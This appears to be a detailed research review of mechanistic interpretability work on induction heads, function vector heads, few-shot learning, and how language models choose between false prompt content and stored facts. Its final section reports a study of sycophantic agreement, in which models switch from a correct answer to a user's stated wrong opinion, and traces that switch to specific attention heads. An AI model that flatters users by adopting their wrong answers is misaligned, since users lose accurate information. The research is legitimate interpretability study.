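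Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the attention heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They used a separate set of tasks to identify the function vector heads. When they simply removed the top heads in each ranking, removing function vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads.

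They then repeated the ablations, controlling for heads that play both roles. When they removed induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still hurt accuracy badly, and the gap widened with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

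This is strong evidence against the broad version for few-shot learning, but the comparison favours function vector heads. Their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends, and using separate tasks doesn't remove that advantage. The control also counts any head that plays both roles as a function vector head. It shows that a model can do few-shot learning without specialised induction heads, but function vector heads might also find the examples by matching.

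*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected function vector heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the answers in the examples, and found that some of them make the correct prediction less likely. Removing helpful and harmful heads together shows only their net effect.

The two kinds of head are also linked in how they develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads began with high induction scores, which declined as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

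Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism, but this doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had a high induction score. They also consider that the heads that change may still do induction alongside something else, their scores dropping because their attention has become more varied. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about step 1,000, long before function vector heads were strong, so early few-shot learning must depend on something else, perhaps induction.

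### Tasks whose labels stand in the prompt

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one of their tasks, the examples label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar". In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. These are accuracies for Llama-3-8B with ten examples, where guessing gives 50%:

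| Task | Intact | Without 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without 3% induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so depth doesn't explain the difference.

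Crosbie and Shutova also tried blocking only the heads' induction pattern, leaving the heads in place. In the word-pair tasks, for example, they stopped a token from attending to tokens that had followed another token of its category. Blocking the pattern in 1% of heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads, so the heads' attention to those positions matters.

One study measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none on ordinary classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is subjective. On the subjectivity task, removing a selected 1% of Llama's attention heads reduced that improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%.

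Much of the disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt comes from the tasks. Every answer here is a label that appears in the examples. Each earlier colon precedes a label, so a head that matches the final colon with earlier ones will attend to "Foo" and "Bar", but exact matching can't choose between them. Crosbie and Shutova compared only the probabilities of the possible labels, so a model that could identify the labels but not choose between them would score 50%. The accuracy was therefore lost in choosing between labels, which in the word-pair task requires the model to treat "mango shark" as similar to "fig panda". This supports Olsson and colleagues' idea of approximate matching better than it supports literal copying.

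Crosbie and Shutova also didn't control for overlap between induction heads and function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left out that control, they too found that removing induction heads hurts few-shot performance. Neither paper applied the control to the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, so we don't know how much of the damage comes from removing pure induction heads.

The evidence is clearer for purely extractive tasks. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models recall a list in order by measuring the probability that, after recalling one item, the model next recalls the item that followed it in the list. Removing 50 induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut this probability from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

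### Training a model without a reward for copying

Ablation shows which components a trained model uses, but the model might have needed induction heads early in training to acquire abilities that later work without them. Şahin and colleagues tested this by changing how they trained a one-billion-parameter model. They first penalised the induction attention pattern, but the model learned to attend to a neighbouring position and copied anyway. They then stopped rewarding the model for copying during training.

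Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the training loss if the same pair of tokens has already occurred in the text. The excluded positions are

$$\mathcal M=\{\,j:\ (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some } i<j\,\}$$

In "lamp seven ox lamp seven ox", the rule excludes the second "seven" and the second "ox" because the pairs "lamp seven" and "seven ox" have already appeared. The second "lamp" still counts because "ox lamp" is new. The rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

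The smaller amount of training signal didn't cause the HAPAX model's 66% drop in accuracy on repeated random sequences. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7% for an ordinary model, 93.5% for a model that ignored as many positions as the HAPAX model but chose them at random, and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. By the end of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads had at some point reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one head in the HAPAX model.

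Yet the HAPAX model did about as well on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which no example had the same answer as the question:

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
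| Spelling rules and counting (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms, synonyms, antonyms (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classification and questions (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The overall averages in the standard test are close partly because large differences on individual tasks cancel out. The HAPAX model can do very badly on tasks with few possible answers. Its accuracy at naming a musician's instrument, a task with only four possible answers, was 1.4%, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary model.

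The second test gives the HAPAX model an advantage that has little to do with abstraction, although the results seem to show that the model is better at abstractive tasks. At every position included in its training loss, the next token has *not* followed the current token before. Training therefore penalizes copying rather than merely not rewarding it. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lower the probability of the token that an induction head would promote.

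In sentiment classification, if the right answer is "positive" and no example may share it, every example must be "negative". Copying a label from the examples then gives the wrong answer, so a model that avoids repeating labels will often be right. A larger HAPAX model, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 28.8% in the standard test and 86.7% when the examples excluded the right answer. The model was probably avoiding the examples' label, since it's hard to see why else excluding the right answer would help so much.

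Tasks with many different answers are a better test, because excluding the right answer changes little. In the standard test, the one-billion-parameter HAPAX model named 42.3% of capitals correctly, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model. It also formed 78.2% of past tenses correctly, compared with 55.3%. Some of this lead may also come from avoiding wrong copies. Even so, a model that copies poorly can clearly learn these tasks, which contradicts the claim that they depend on strong token copying.

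How far this generalises is less certain. Many of the accuracies are too low to be informative, such as 2.2% against 0.7% for antonyms. The main comparison used one random seed per model, but two further seeds, run on different hardware with a different number format, showed the same trends. So did the 2.8-billion-parameter pair, which scored 25.2% with HAPAX and 23.0% without it in the standard test. All these models are small by current standards, and abilities that appear only in larger models could develop differently.

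HAPAX also allows other kinds of copying. A name that returns after a different word still counts towards the loss, and so does a pair of tokens that resembles an earlier pair. A stricter version also excluded these similar pairs from the loss, bringing the total excluded to 52.5% of the training text. Accuracy on repeated random sequences fell by 89%, and average accuracy on the abstractive tasks was 10.9%, about half the ordinary model's. This could mean that abstractive learning depends on approximate matching, or just that the model lost too much of its training signal. A control that ignored 52.5% of positions at random would help distinguish these explanations, but Şahin and colleagues ran the random control only at the lower rate.

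### Why the loss difference mostly measures copying

Yin and Steinhardt call Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, the token-loss difference:

$$\Delta=L_{50}-L_{500}$$

A model can raise this number just by learning to copy, because later positions have more preceding text to copy from. Suppose copying can predict 10% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500, and a new copying circuit cuts the loss on each of those tokens by 1.6 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.16 nats at position 50 and 0.56 at position 500. The difference between the two average losses grows by 0.4 nats, even if the model has learned nothing else about using its context.

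Şahin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The ordinary model's token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, as usual, but the HAPAX model's got worse over time. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the difference using only texts where copying could predict neither of the two tokens. On these texts, the ordinary model no longer showed the abrupt rise, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

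Yin and Steinhardt's ablations also affected the two measures differently. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, although this gap shrank in larger models. But removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did.

The drop in loss between early and late tokens can also grow because the early predictions got worse. Olsson and colleagues noticed that ablating most of the other attention heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They suggested that damaging a model's ordinary prediction leaves it more to gain from context. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, report a similar case in a model that applies one block of layers twice. Its loss fell more between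 early and late tokens than an ordinary model's of the same depth, but it was still worse at predicting the late tokens.

### Adding copying instead of removing it

If few-shot learning depended on copying, better copying should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, inserted short copying exercises into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same or reverse order. Some models saw only one order, and others saw a random mixture of both. The exercises strengthened induction heads but didn't consistently improve few-shot accuracy. At one billion parameters, the best model trained with exercises, which had seen the mixture, averaged 24.3% on 14 standard benchmarks, against 24.2% for the model trained without them. The model trained on natural text alone did best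 on a second set of tasks, many of which involve selecting or altering a word in the prompt.

When Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. It fell most in models trained only on natural text, apparently because the extra exercises given to the other models had created redundant copying heads. A high induction score is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on a head.

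Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built copying into the output of the model. In the educational web text they used for training, about 60% of tokens had already appeared somewhere in the preceding context of up to 4,000 tokens. Their added component points to earlier positions and gives probability to the tokens that stand there. The final prediction for a token $v$ is a mixture:

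$$p(v)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v)+\lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction and the model chooses $\lambda$ anew at each position. They trained pairs of models, with and without this component, at sizes up to 1.7 billion parameters.

In the largest pair of models with ordinary attention, the component raised the score on the few-shot tasks of LongBench, a benchmark with long prompts, from 20.7 to 28.3. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks with no examples in the prompt rose only from 62.5% to 63.1%. Of those seven, LAMBADA, where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage, had the largest gain.

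Copying may not have caused the few-shot gain, so the gain may not support the broad hypothesis. When Godey and Artzi kept the new component but stopped its training signal from reaching the rest of the network, most of the overall benefit disappeared. The component also gave no benefit in models that predict single bytes, which have only 257 possible outputs. They conclude that it helps mainly by providing a second path for the training signal, since the ordinary output layer loses over 99% of that signal's magnitude when the vocabulary is large. Predictions also improved for tokens that the component doesn't copy.

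The new models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did. Yet in a test with 128 tokens, their attention layers contained only four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. The number of induction heads therefore doesn't measure how well a model can copy.

### When copying and combining give different answers

In most few-shot tests, a right answer doesn't reveal how the model found it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task with made-up words where copying the most similar example gives a wrong answer:

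| Prompt | Form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

The right answer is "wug-or-nak", which combines the endings for "big" and "many". Copying from "big one zud" gives "wug-or-um". A token induction head would also make "um" more likely, because it is the only ending that has followed "or" before.

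Yang and colleagues tested 17 models and compared the probabilities of these two answers. Six models gave at least 70% of the combined probability to the copied answer, eight gave at least 70% to the right one, and three fell in between. Model size doesn't explain the split. Pythia-12B gave 80% to the copied answer, while Qwen3-1.7B, which is newer and much smaller, gave it 9%.

To see which part of the prompt controlled the answer, they blocked attention from the final position to different parts. Blocking the misleading ending "um" made Pythia-2.8B prefer the right answer, while blocking the word "many" in the question made Qwen3-8B prefer the copied one.

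A model can stop following the nearest example long before it can do the task. In OLMo-2-7B, the question replaced the misleading example as the main influence on the model's answer between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. The model picked the right form out of four more often than chance only from about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the right form unaided on at least 15% of prompts at about 3.6 trillion.

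Suppressing copying didn't speed this up. Yang and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty on ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer. The heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the right form. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model further on text in which 3% consisted of similar puzzles with answers. After 50 million tokens, it wrote the right form 56% of the time. Similar training for larger models didn't improve their results on other tests of combining rules. Exercises built from real documents made a model better at using labels that the prompt had redefined, by 17.6 percentage points on one dataset, but didn't help with the made-up endings.

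The better models in these results may still be copying. Both "or" and "nak" are in the prompt, so a model could answer correctly by copying each of them, provided that the question determines which pieces it copies. The task isn't clearly extractive or abstractive, since the pieces of the answer are in the prompt but the whole answer isn't. The results suggest that few-shot learning consists of several abilities that models acquire at different times and from different kinds of text, so one type of head is unlikely to explain most of it.

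### What remains of the broad hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues' claim holds up best for the measure they used, but that measure mostly reflects copying. Induction heads also matter for few-shot tasks whose answers appear in the prompt. The ablations and HAPAX both suggest that a model can do abstractive tasks without most of its exact token copying. This finding fits the dual-route model. It also fits the associative-memory account if the examples help retrieve an answer from the weights, but none of these experiments shows that retrieval works the way that account describes.

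The effect of removing induction heads also depends on the model's architecture. Kapl and colleagues found that removal hurt few-shot performance more in models that reuse layers, or that grow by duplicating layers during training, than in an ordinary model.

The most plausible remaining version of the idea is that abstractive learning uses the same search as induction but passes on something other than a token. A function vector head at the last colon of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" might find "Athens" and "Beijing" because both follow a colon, and then pass on the relation between country and capital. One of Şahin and colleagues' ablations is some evidence for this, since removing just two previous-token heads from their ordinary model brought few-shot accuracy close to zero. But previous-token heads also help assemble words from several tokens, so removing them could have damaged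 the model in other ways.

A more precise ablation could settle the question for trained models. In a large model that does well on abstractive tasks, researchers could remove the previous-token heads' contribution only from the keys of the function vector heads, leaving its other uses intact. If accuracy collapsed, function vector heads would be finding the examples the way induction heads do. If accuracy held and backup heads weren't compensating, that would be strong evidence against the broad hypothesis for these tasks.

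Whether models need induction to *learn* abstractive tasks is a separate question. Testing this would require a version of HAPAX that neither rewards nor punishes copying. It would ignore every position where the current token has occurred before, whatever comes next. This would exclude much more of the text, so the test would need a random control of the same size and a much larger training set.

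## What decides between prompt and stored knowledge in large language models?

Removing induction heads hurts a model's performance most on tasks whose answer is in the prompt. If the prompt contains a false statement, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from its weights.

"London" could win in several ways. In Wang and Sato's two-layer model, a copying head outvotes recall by adding more to the logit of "London" than the stored knowledge adds to that of "Warsaw". Jiang and colleagues propose instead that the words of the prompt redirect recall, so that the weights themselves return a different answer. It is also possible that the same heads do both jobs, passing on a stored fact after one prompt and a copied word after another. These explanations predict different results:

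| Explanation | Effect of removing the copying heads | Effect of a word related to a wrong answer that isn't in the prompt | Role of a head across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying outvotes recall | stored answer returns | little | stays the same |
| Related words redirect recall | little | wrong answer becomes more likely | no prediction |
| The same heads carry both signals | may damage recall too | no prediction | can reverse |

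### How often models follow a false statement

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open-weight models on six kinds of fact, including capitals, official languages and the authors of books. They put either one false sentence before the question or a fluent false passage of about 120 tokens. Here is how often six of the models gave the false answer:

| Model | One false sentence | False passage |
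|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia-12B | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 40% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 94% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 44% | 75% |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning 14B | 81% | 97% |

The passage was more effective than the single sentence at overriding the stored answer in all 31 models. With one sentence, larger models gave the stored answer more often. Further training after the main run had no consistent effect. It made the Qwen3 models follow the false sentence more often, while the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 followed it less often.

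These figures exaggerate override in small models, because a prompt can't displace a fact that the model never stored. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters got none of the book authors right, even without a false statement in the prompt. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, since models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had stored at least 85% of them. Averaged over all 31 models, the stored answer prevailed over the false one 30% of the time for capitals and 58% for official languages.

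The test also differs from ordinary use. Fouilhé and colleagues needed access to the models' probabilities, so they used only open-weight models, none with more than 32 billion parameters. They gave every model plain text without the usual chat format and let it write only ten tokens, too few for the reasoning models to reason.

After the false sentence, the wording of the question strongly affected how often Qwen3-14B gave the stored capital. It almost never did so when the prompt ended with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but it did 71% of the time when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is" and 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

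Exact token copying would produce the opposite result. The last two endings repeat several tokens of the false sentence, so an induction head can easily find "London" after the earlier "is". The first ending has no such match. Its last token is a colon, and the only earlier colon comes after "Q", so an exact match there would promote "What". Yet this was the ending where Qwen3-14B followed the false sentence. Perhaps the question format makes the prompt look like a reading test, where the answer should come from the text.

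### Memory heads and context heads

The early head-level studies looked for attention heads that promote either the answer in the prompt or the stored one. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. To measure directly which city each head promotes, they compared the head's output with the output vectors of the two cities. In Pythia-1.4B they chose one "memory head" and one "in-context head" and multiplied each head's value vectors by a constant.

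Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 worked best, raising the model's rate of in-context answers from 26% to 86% and lowering its rate of stored answers from 43% to 4%. Increasing stored answers was harder, and strengthening the memory head raised their rate only to 50%.

A negative multiplier reverses a head's effect instead of just removing it, so the head suppresses the answer it normally supports. The experiment therefore shows that one head can control the outcome, but not that this head normally decides it. The head also seems to supply geographic information rather than a general preference for memory, because its weights mainly promote place names and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, where both the stored and the in-context answers became less common.

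Yu and colleagues also found that models were more likely to recall a country's capital if the country appeared often in the training text. Wang and Sato's formula can explain this, because displacing a strongly stored answer takes a larger boost. But a frequently mentioned false city, such as Beijing, was less likely to override the stored answer than a rare one, such as Palikir. The formula predicts the opposite, but the result makes statistical sense, since an unusual next word is better evidence that the text follows its own rule.

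Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that some attention heads favour the stored answer by suppressing the prompt's answer, without promoting the stored one. They tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts based on CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false word ("Google") a higher probability than the true one ("Apple") in 96% of cases. Two heads in its last layers, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for about 70% of all the head contributions that favoured the true word. Both attended to the false word in the prompt and lowered its logit.

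Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. So some heads suppress whatever the others copy, which means the answer doesn't depend just on the sum of one copying effect and one recall effect. Wang and Sato's formula has no term for these suppressing heads.

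Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and found the same heads, but also several problems. GPT-2 small had stored the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts it had stored. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of these included the maker in the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator". The model can copy the true answer from such prompts, so a "factual" answer needn't come from stored knowledge. On most other topics, the model still favored the false word most of the time after the intervention.

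Dotsinski and colleagues then replaced the repeated sentence with a question. GPT-2 small gave the true answer to about half of these prompts without any intervention, compared with 5% when the sentence was repeated. Exact repetition therefore seems to matter much more for this model than for Qwen3-14B. When they also strengthened the two suppressing heads, false answers fell from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. The model now predicted neither word in about 1,400 cases, which would be expected if the heads suppress a copied word without retrieving the fact.

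The method was much less effective on Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the head that most favoured the false word, or strengthening two that favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The relevant signals may be spread over more heads in this model, or the method may have missed the important ones. Dotsinski and colleagues identified heads by comparing each head's output directly with the words' output vectors, which overlooks heads that act through later layers.

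Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used patching to avoid some of these problems. They took each head's output from a run with a placeholder in place of the false capital. They inserted this output into the original run, held the other heads fixed and measured how much one answer's lead over the other changed. Then they removed the heads that worked against the answer they wanted.

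For questions about capitals, removing context heads raised the average rate of stored answers in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the rate of in-context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The same heads had a smaller effect on other relations. For example, when Jin and colleagues removed GPT-2 XL's context heads, the rate of stored answers about countries rose only from 37% to 51%.

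This is good evidence that copying heads cause many overrides in these models. It also shows that recall depends on attention. Jin and colleagues found that early feed-forward layers add information to the country's name and later heads carry the stored capital from there to the end of the prompt. In Wang and Sato's model, by contrast, stored knowledge reaches the output through a feed-forward layer and doesn't need a head.

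### Heads that change sides

If memory heads and context heads are separate, they should keep their roles when the false text changes. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this in Gemma-2B with the same two kinds of false text, a single sentence and a coherent passage. They ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the false answer after a single sentence, and then removed the same heads after a passage:

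| Head removed | Change in the false answer's probability, after one sentence | The same, after a passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four strongest memory heads became context heads when the prompt contained a passage. Removing more heads also did not always make the true answer more likely. After a false passage, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing any one of them alone had increased it.

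Li and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that influential heads contribute to both memory and context at the same time. The reversals don't quite establish that, because a head that retrieves whatever matches its query could carry only one signal at a time and still favor memory in one prompt and context in another. Removing a head also changes the input to later heads, which may respond differently when the prompt is a sentence than when it is a passage. But the results show that "memory head" describes a head's effect with a particular type of prompt.

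Their remedy therefore uses heads that help with every type of prompt and runs the model twice. The first run records these heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them back in, so that changes to early heads don't distort the correction for later ones. In Gemma, this raised average accuracy on six kinds of fact from 11% to 75% after a false sentence and from 0.2% to 73% after a false passage. Jin and colleagues' pruning method reached 41% and 42%.

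Li and colleagues also constructed a two-layer model in which one head holds both abilities. From the last token of the prompt, this head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of that token, with a weight proportional to $e^{C_1}$, and to the subject of a stored fact, with a weight proportional to $e^{C_2}$. It turns the first into a vote of strength $C_3$ for the copied token and the second into a vote of strength $C_4$ for the stored answer. The stored answer wins if

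$$e^{C_1}C_3<e^{C_2}C_4$$

Gradient descent can produce such a head in a simplified version of the model. In this model, copying and recall share a fixed amount of attention, so strengthening one weakens the other. In Wang and Sato's model, by contrast, the prompt can outweigh the stored term but can't reduce it.

### Does repeating a false statement help?

When attention is sharp, Wang and Sato's formula predicts that repeating an unopposed statement has no effect. Jiang and colleagues found that override increased with repetition, but the sentences they added often lacked the kind of token match that the formula assumes.

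In a closer test, Fouilhé and colleagues put one, two, four or eight copies of the false sentence before the question and recorded whether each Pythia model gave "London" or "Warsaw" the higher probability. With one copy, the false city had the higher probability in 29% of prompts for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, 51% for the 12-billion-parameter model and 96% for the smallest model. With two copies, the figures ranged from 85% to 97% across the models, and further copies made little difference. So the number of copies matters even when nothing in the prompt contradicts them.

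Weaker attention could explain part of this. Suppose a head treats the final colon like the "is" in the false sentence, so that every "London" is a match. The sentence has about seven tokens and the question about eleven. With $K$ copies, there are $K$ matches and $6K+11$ other tokens, so the matches receive this fraction of the head's attention:

$$\frac{K e^{\tau_2}}{K e^{\tau_2}+6K+11}$$

If $\tau_2=3$, the fraction is 54% for one copy, 64% for two, 70% for four and 73% for eight. The second copy makes the largest difference, and later ones add less and less, as in the experiment.

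The size of the effect is harder to explain. Whatever the value of $\tau_2$, a second copy can increase the matches' attention by at most 48%, because it also adds six irrelevant tokens. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the second copy changed the outcome in more than half of the prompts. In all of these prompts, the stored answer's lead would have to fall in a narrow range, such as 6 to 9 logits. That seems unlikely, because models store common countries much more firmly than rare ones.

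Li and colleagues' construction has a similar limit. Each copy of the sentence adds another "London" to copy from, but also another "Poland" to recall from, and the question mentions Poland once more. With $K$ copies, the ratio of copying to recall is therefore proportional to $K/(K+1)$. A second copy raises the ratio by a third, and however many copies are added, it stays below twice its value with one copy.

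Other results also suggest that attention spread too thinly isn't the whole explanation. If it were, irrelevant text between the false statement and the question should weaken the override. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the two, the rate of false answers fell by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3, but rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. When they put the same text before the false statement instead, keeping the prompt the same length, Pythia-2.8B's rate was only 41%.

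If attention is weaker, the formula can therefore explain the direction of the repetition effect, but probably not its full size. Cue-based recall also predicts that repetition helps, because each copy adds votes, so this test is stronger evidence against sharp attention than against copying. Measuring how much attention the copying heads give to "London" as the number of copies increases would show whether attention drives the effect.

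Fouilhé and colleagues also tested how naming other cities in the prompt affects the answer "London". They inserted 128 tokens (about 18 sentences) of true statements such as "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi". If a head counted every city that followed "is", the share of "London" would fall from 1 to about 1/19, and its boost would almost disappear. The rate of false answers fell from 89% to 49% in Pythia-410M and from 51% to 31% in Pythia-12B, but rose from 29% to 41% in Pythia-2.8B. The models evidently give more weight to the sentence about Poland than to the others, and to do that they must match more than the last token.

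A case with one true and one false statement fits the formula better. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence about a country's capital, then a false one, then the question. The model gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, compared with 59% when the prompt contained only the false sentence. In the formula, the two cities have equal shares, so their boosts cancel and stored knowledge determines the answer. But a theory of recall cues would also predict that a true statement helps.

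### Choosing among several earlier successors

Real induction heads differ in how they weight earlier successors. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and looked at induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mainly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all about equally. A fourth spread its attention over the tokens around each match.

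Some of these heads also ignored misleading matches. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times in mixed order. One head attended to all the earlier versions at first, but later mainly to copies of the current one.

Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head learns from its prediction errors. A simpler explanation is that it matches several preceding tokens, as in D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit. Early in the sequence, there may be no earlier copy of the current version, so the best available matches are partial. Under either explanation, the head's choice depends on more than how often each successor appeared.

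In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured how position in the prompt affects the predictions of whole models. They repeated one token several times with random tokens in between, ended the prompt with that token, and recorded the probability of each token that had immediately followed it earlier. They averaged over 5,000 such prompts so that the choice of random tokens could not favour any position.

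Seven models all gave extra probability to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the repeated token, but the positions with the largest boost varied by model. They were the later ones in Mistral-7B and the early ones in Falcon-Mamba. In Gemma-2-9B, they were in the middle when there were few repetitions and at the end when there were many. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention heads, so a bias towards certain positions doesn't require attention.

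In 13 of 16 comparisons across the four transformers, removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered the probability of these successors more than removing random heads did. The differences were tiny, at most 0.0002. The successors had low probabilities even before any heads were removed, because random text contains little evidence that a sequence will repeat.

Bajaj and colleagues also tested retrieval from a more specific cue. They placed five three-token episodes in a long random text. The episodes shared a middle token, but each had its own first and last tokens. When the prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode, most of the models usually ranked the right last token highest, but often gave some probability to the other four. Removing 50 or 100 induction heads often made these mistakes worse. So induction heads help a model use the token before the shared one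 to choose among successors, and also help it copy the one it chooses.

These biases complicate any single rule for when context overrides stored knowledge. Two false answers with equal shares can have different chances of overriding it because of their positions in the prompt, and the better position depends on the model.

### Override without shared words

Jiang and colleagues found that "Do not think of France" makes "French" a more likely answer, which token copying alone can't explain. Ortu and colleagues' data show weaker evidence of the same effect. The more similar the true and false answers were in meaning, the more often models favored the true one. Pythia-6.9B favored it almost 45% of the time for the most similar pairs, against 30% overall. A false answer such as "Google" may help a model recall "Apple" because the two companies share many associations. But copying "Google" could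 also make "Apple" more likely if the two words have similar vectors, and the same is true of "France" and "French".

Larger models respond to negation, so a theory that treats every word as just a cue can't fully explain them. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed "is London" to "is not London", the rate at which the false city won stayed at about 96% in the smallest Pythia model but fell from 51% to 9% in Pythia-12B.

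The most detailed evidence on override without shared words comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They studied multiple-choice science questions with a user's wrong opinion added to the prompt, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion but incorrectly with it, so the study explains such changes but doesn't show how common they are.

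To separate the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of choosing an answer, Chen and colleagues made a second set of prompts without an opinion, in which the correct answer and a wrong one swapped letters. The model's answer changed from, say, D to B in both sets, but this was a mistake only in the set with opinions. The researchers then copied the residual stream at the last token from a run on the original question into the run on each changed prompt, one layer at a time.

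In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this began to restore the original letter at about layer 12 in the opinion prompts, but only from layer 17 onwards in the exchanged-letter prompts. The opinion had therefore reached the last position several layers before the model retrieved an answer. Chen and colleagues traced it to a small set of early heads. Removing these heads eliminated most of the agreement with wrong opinions but barely changed accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models they tested, from the Mistral and Gemma families, more heads carried the opinion.

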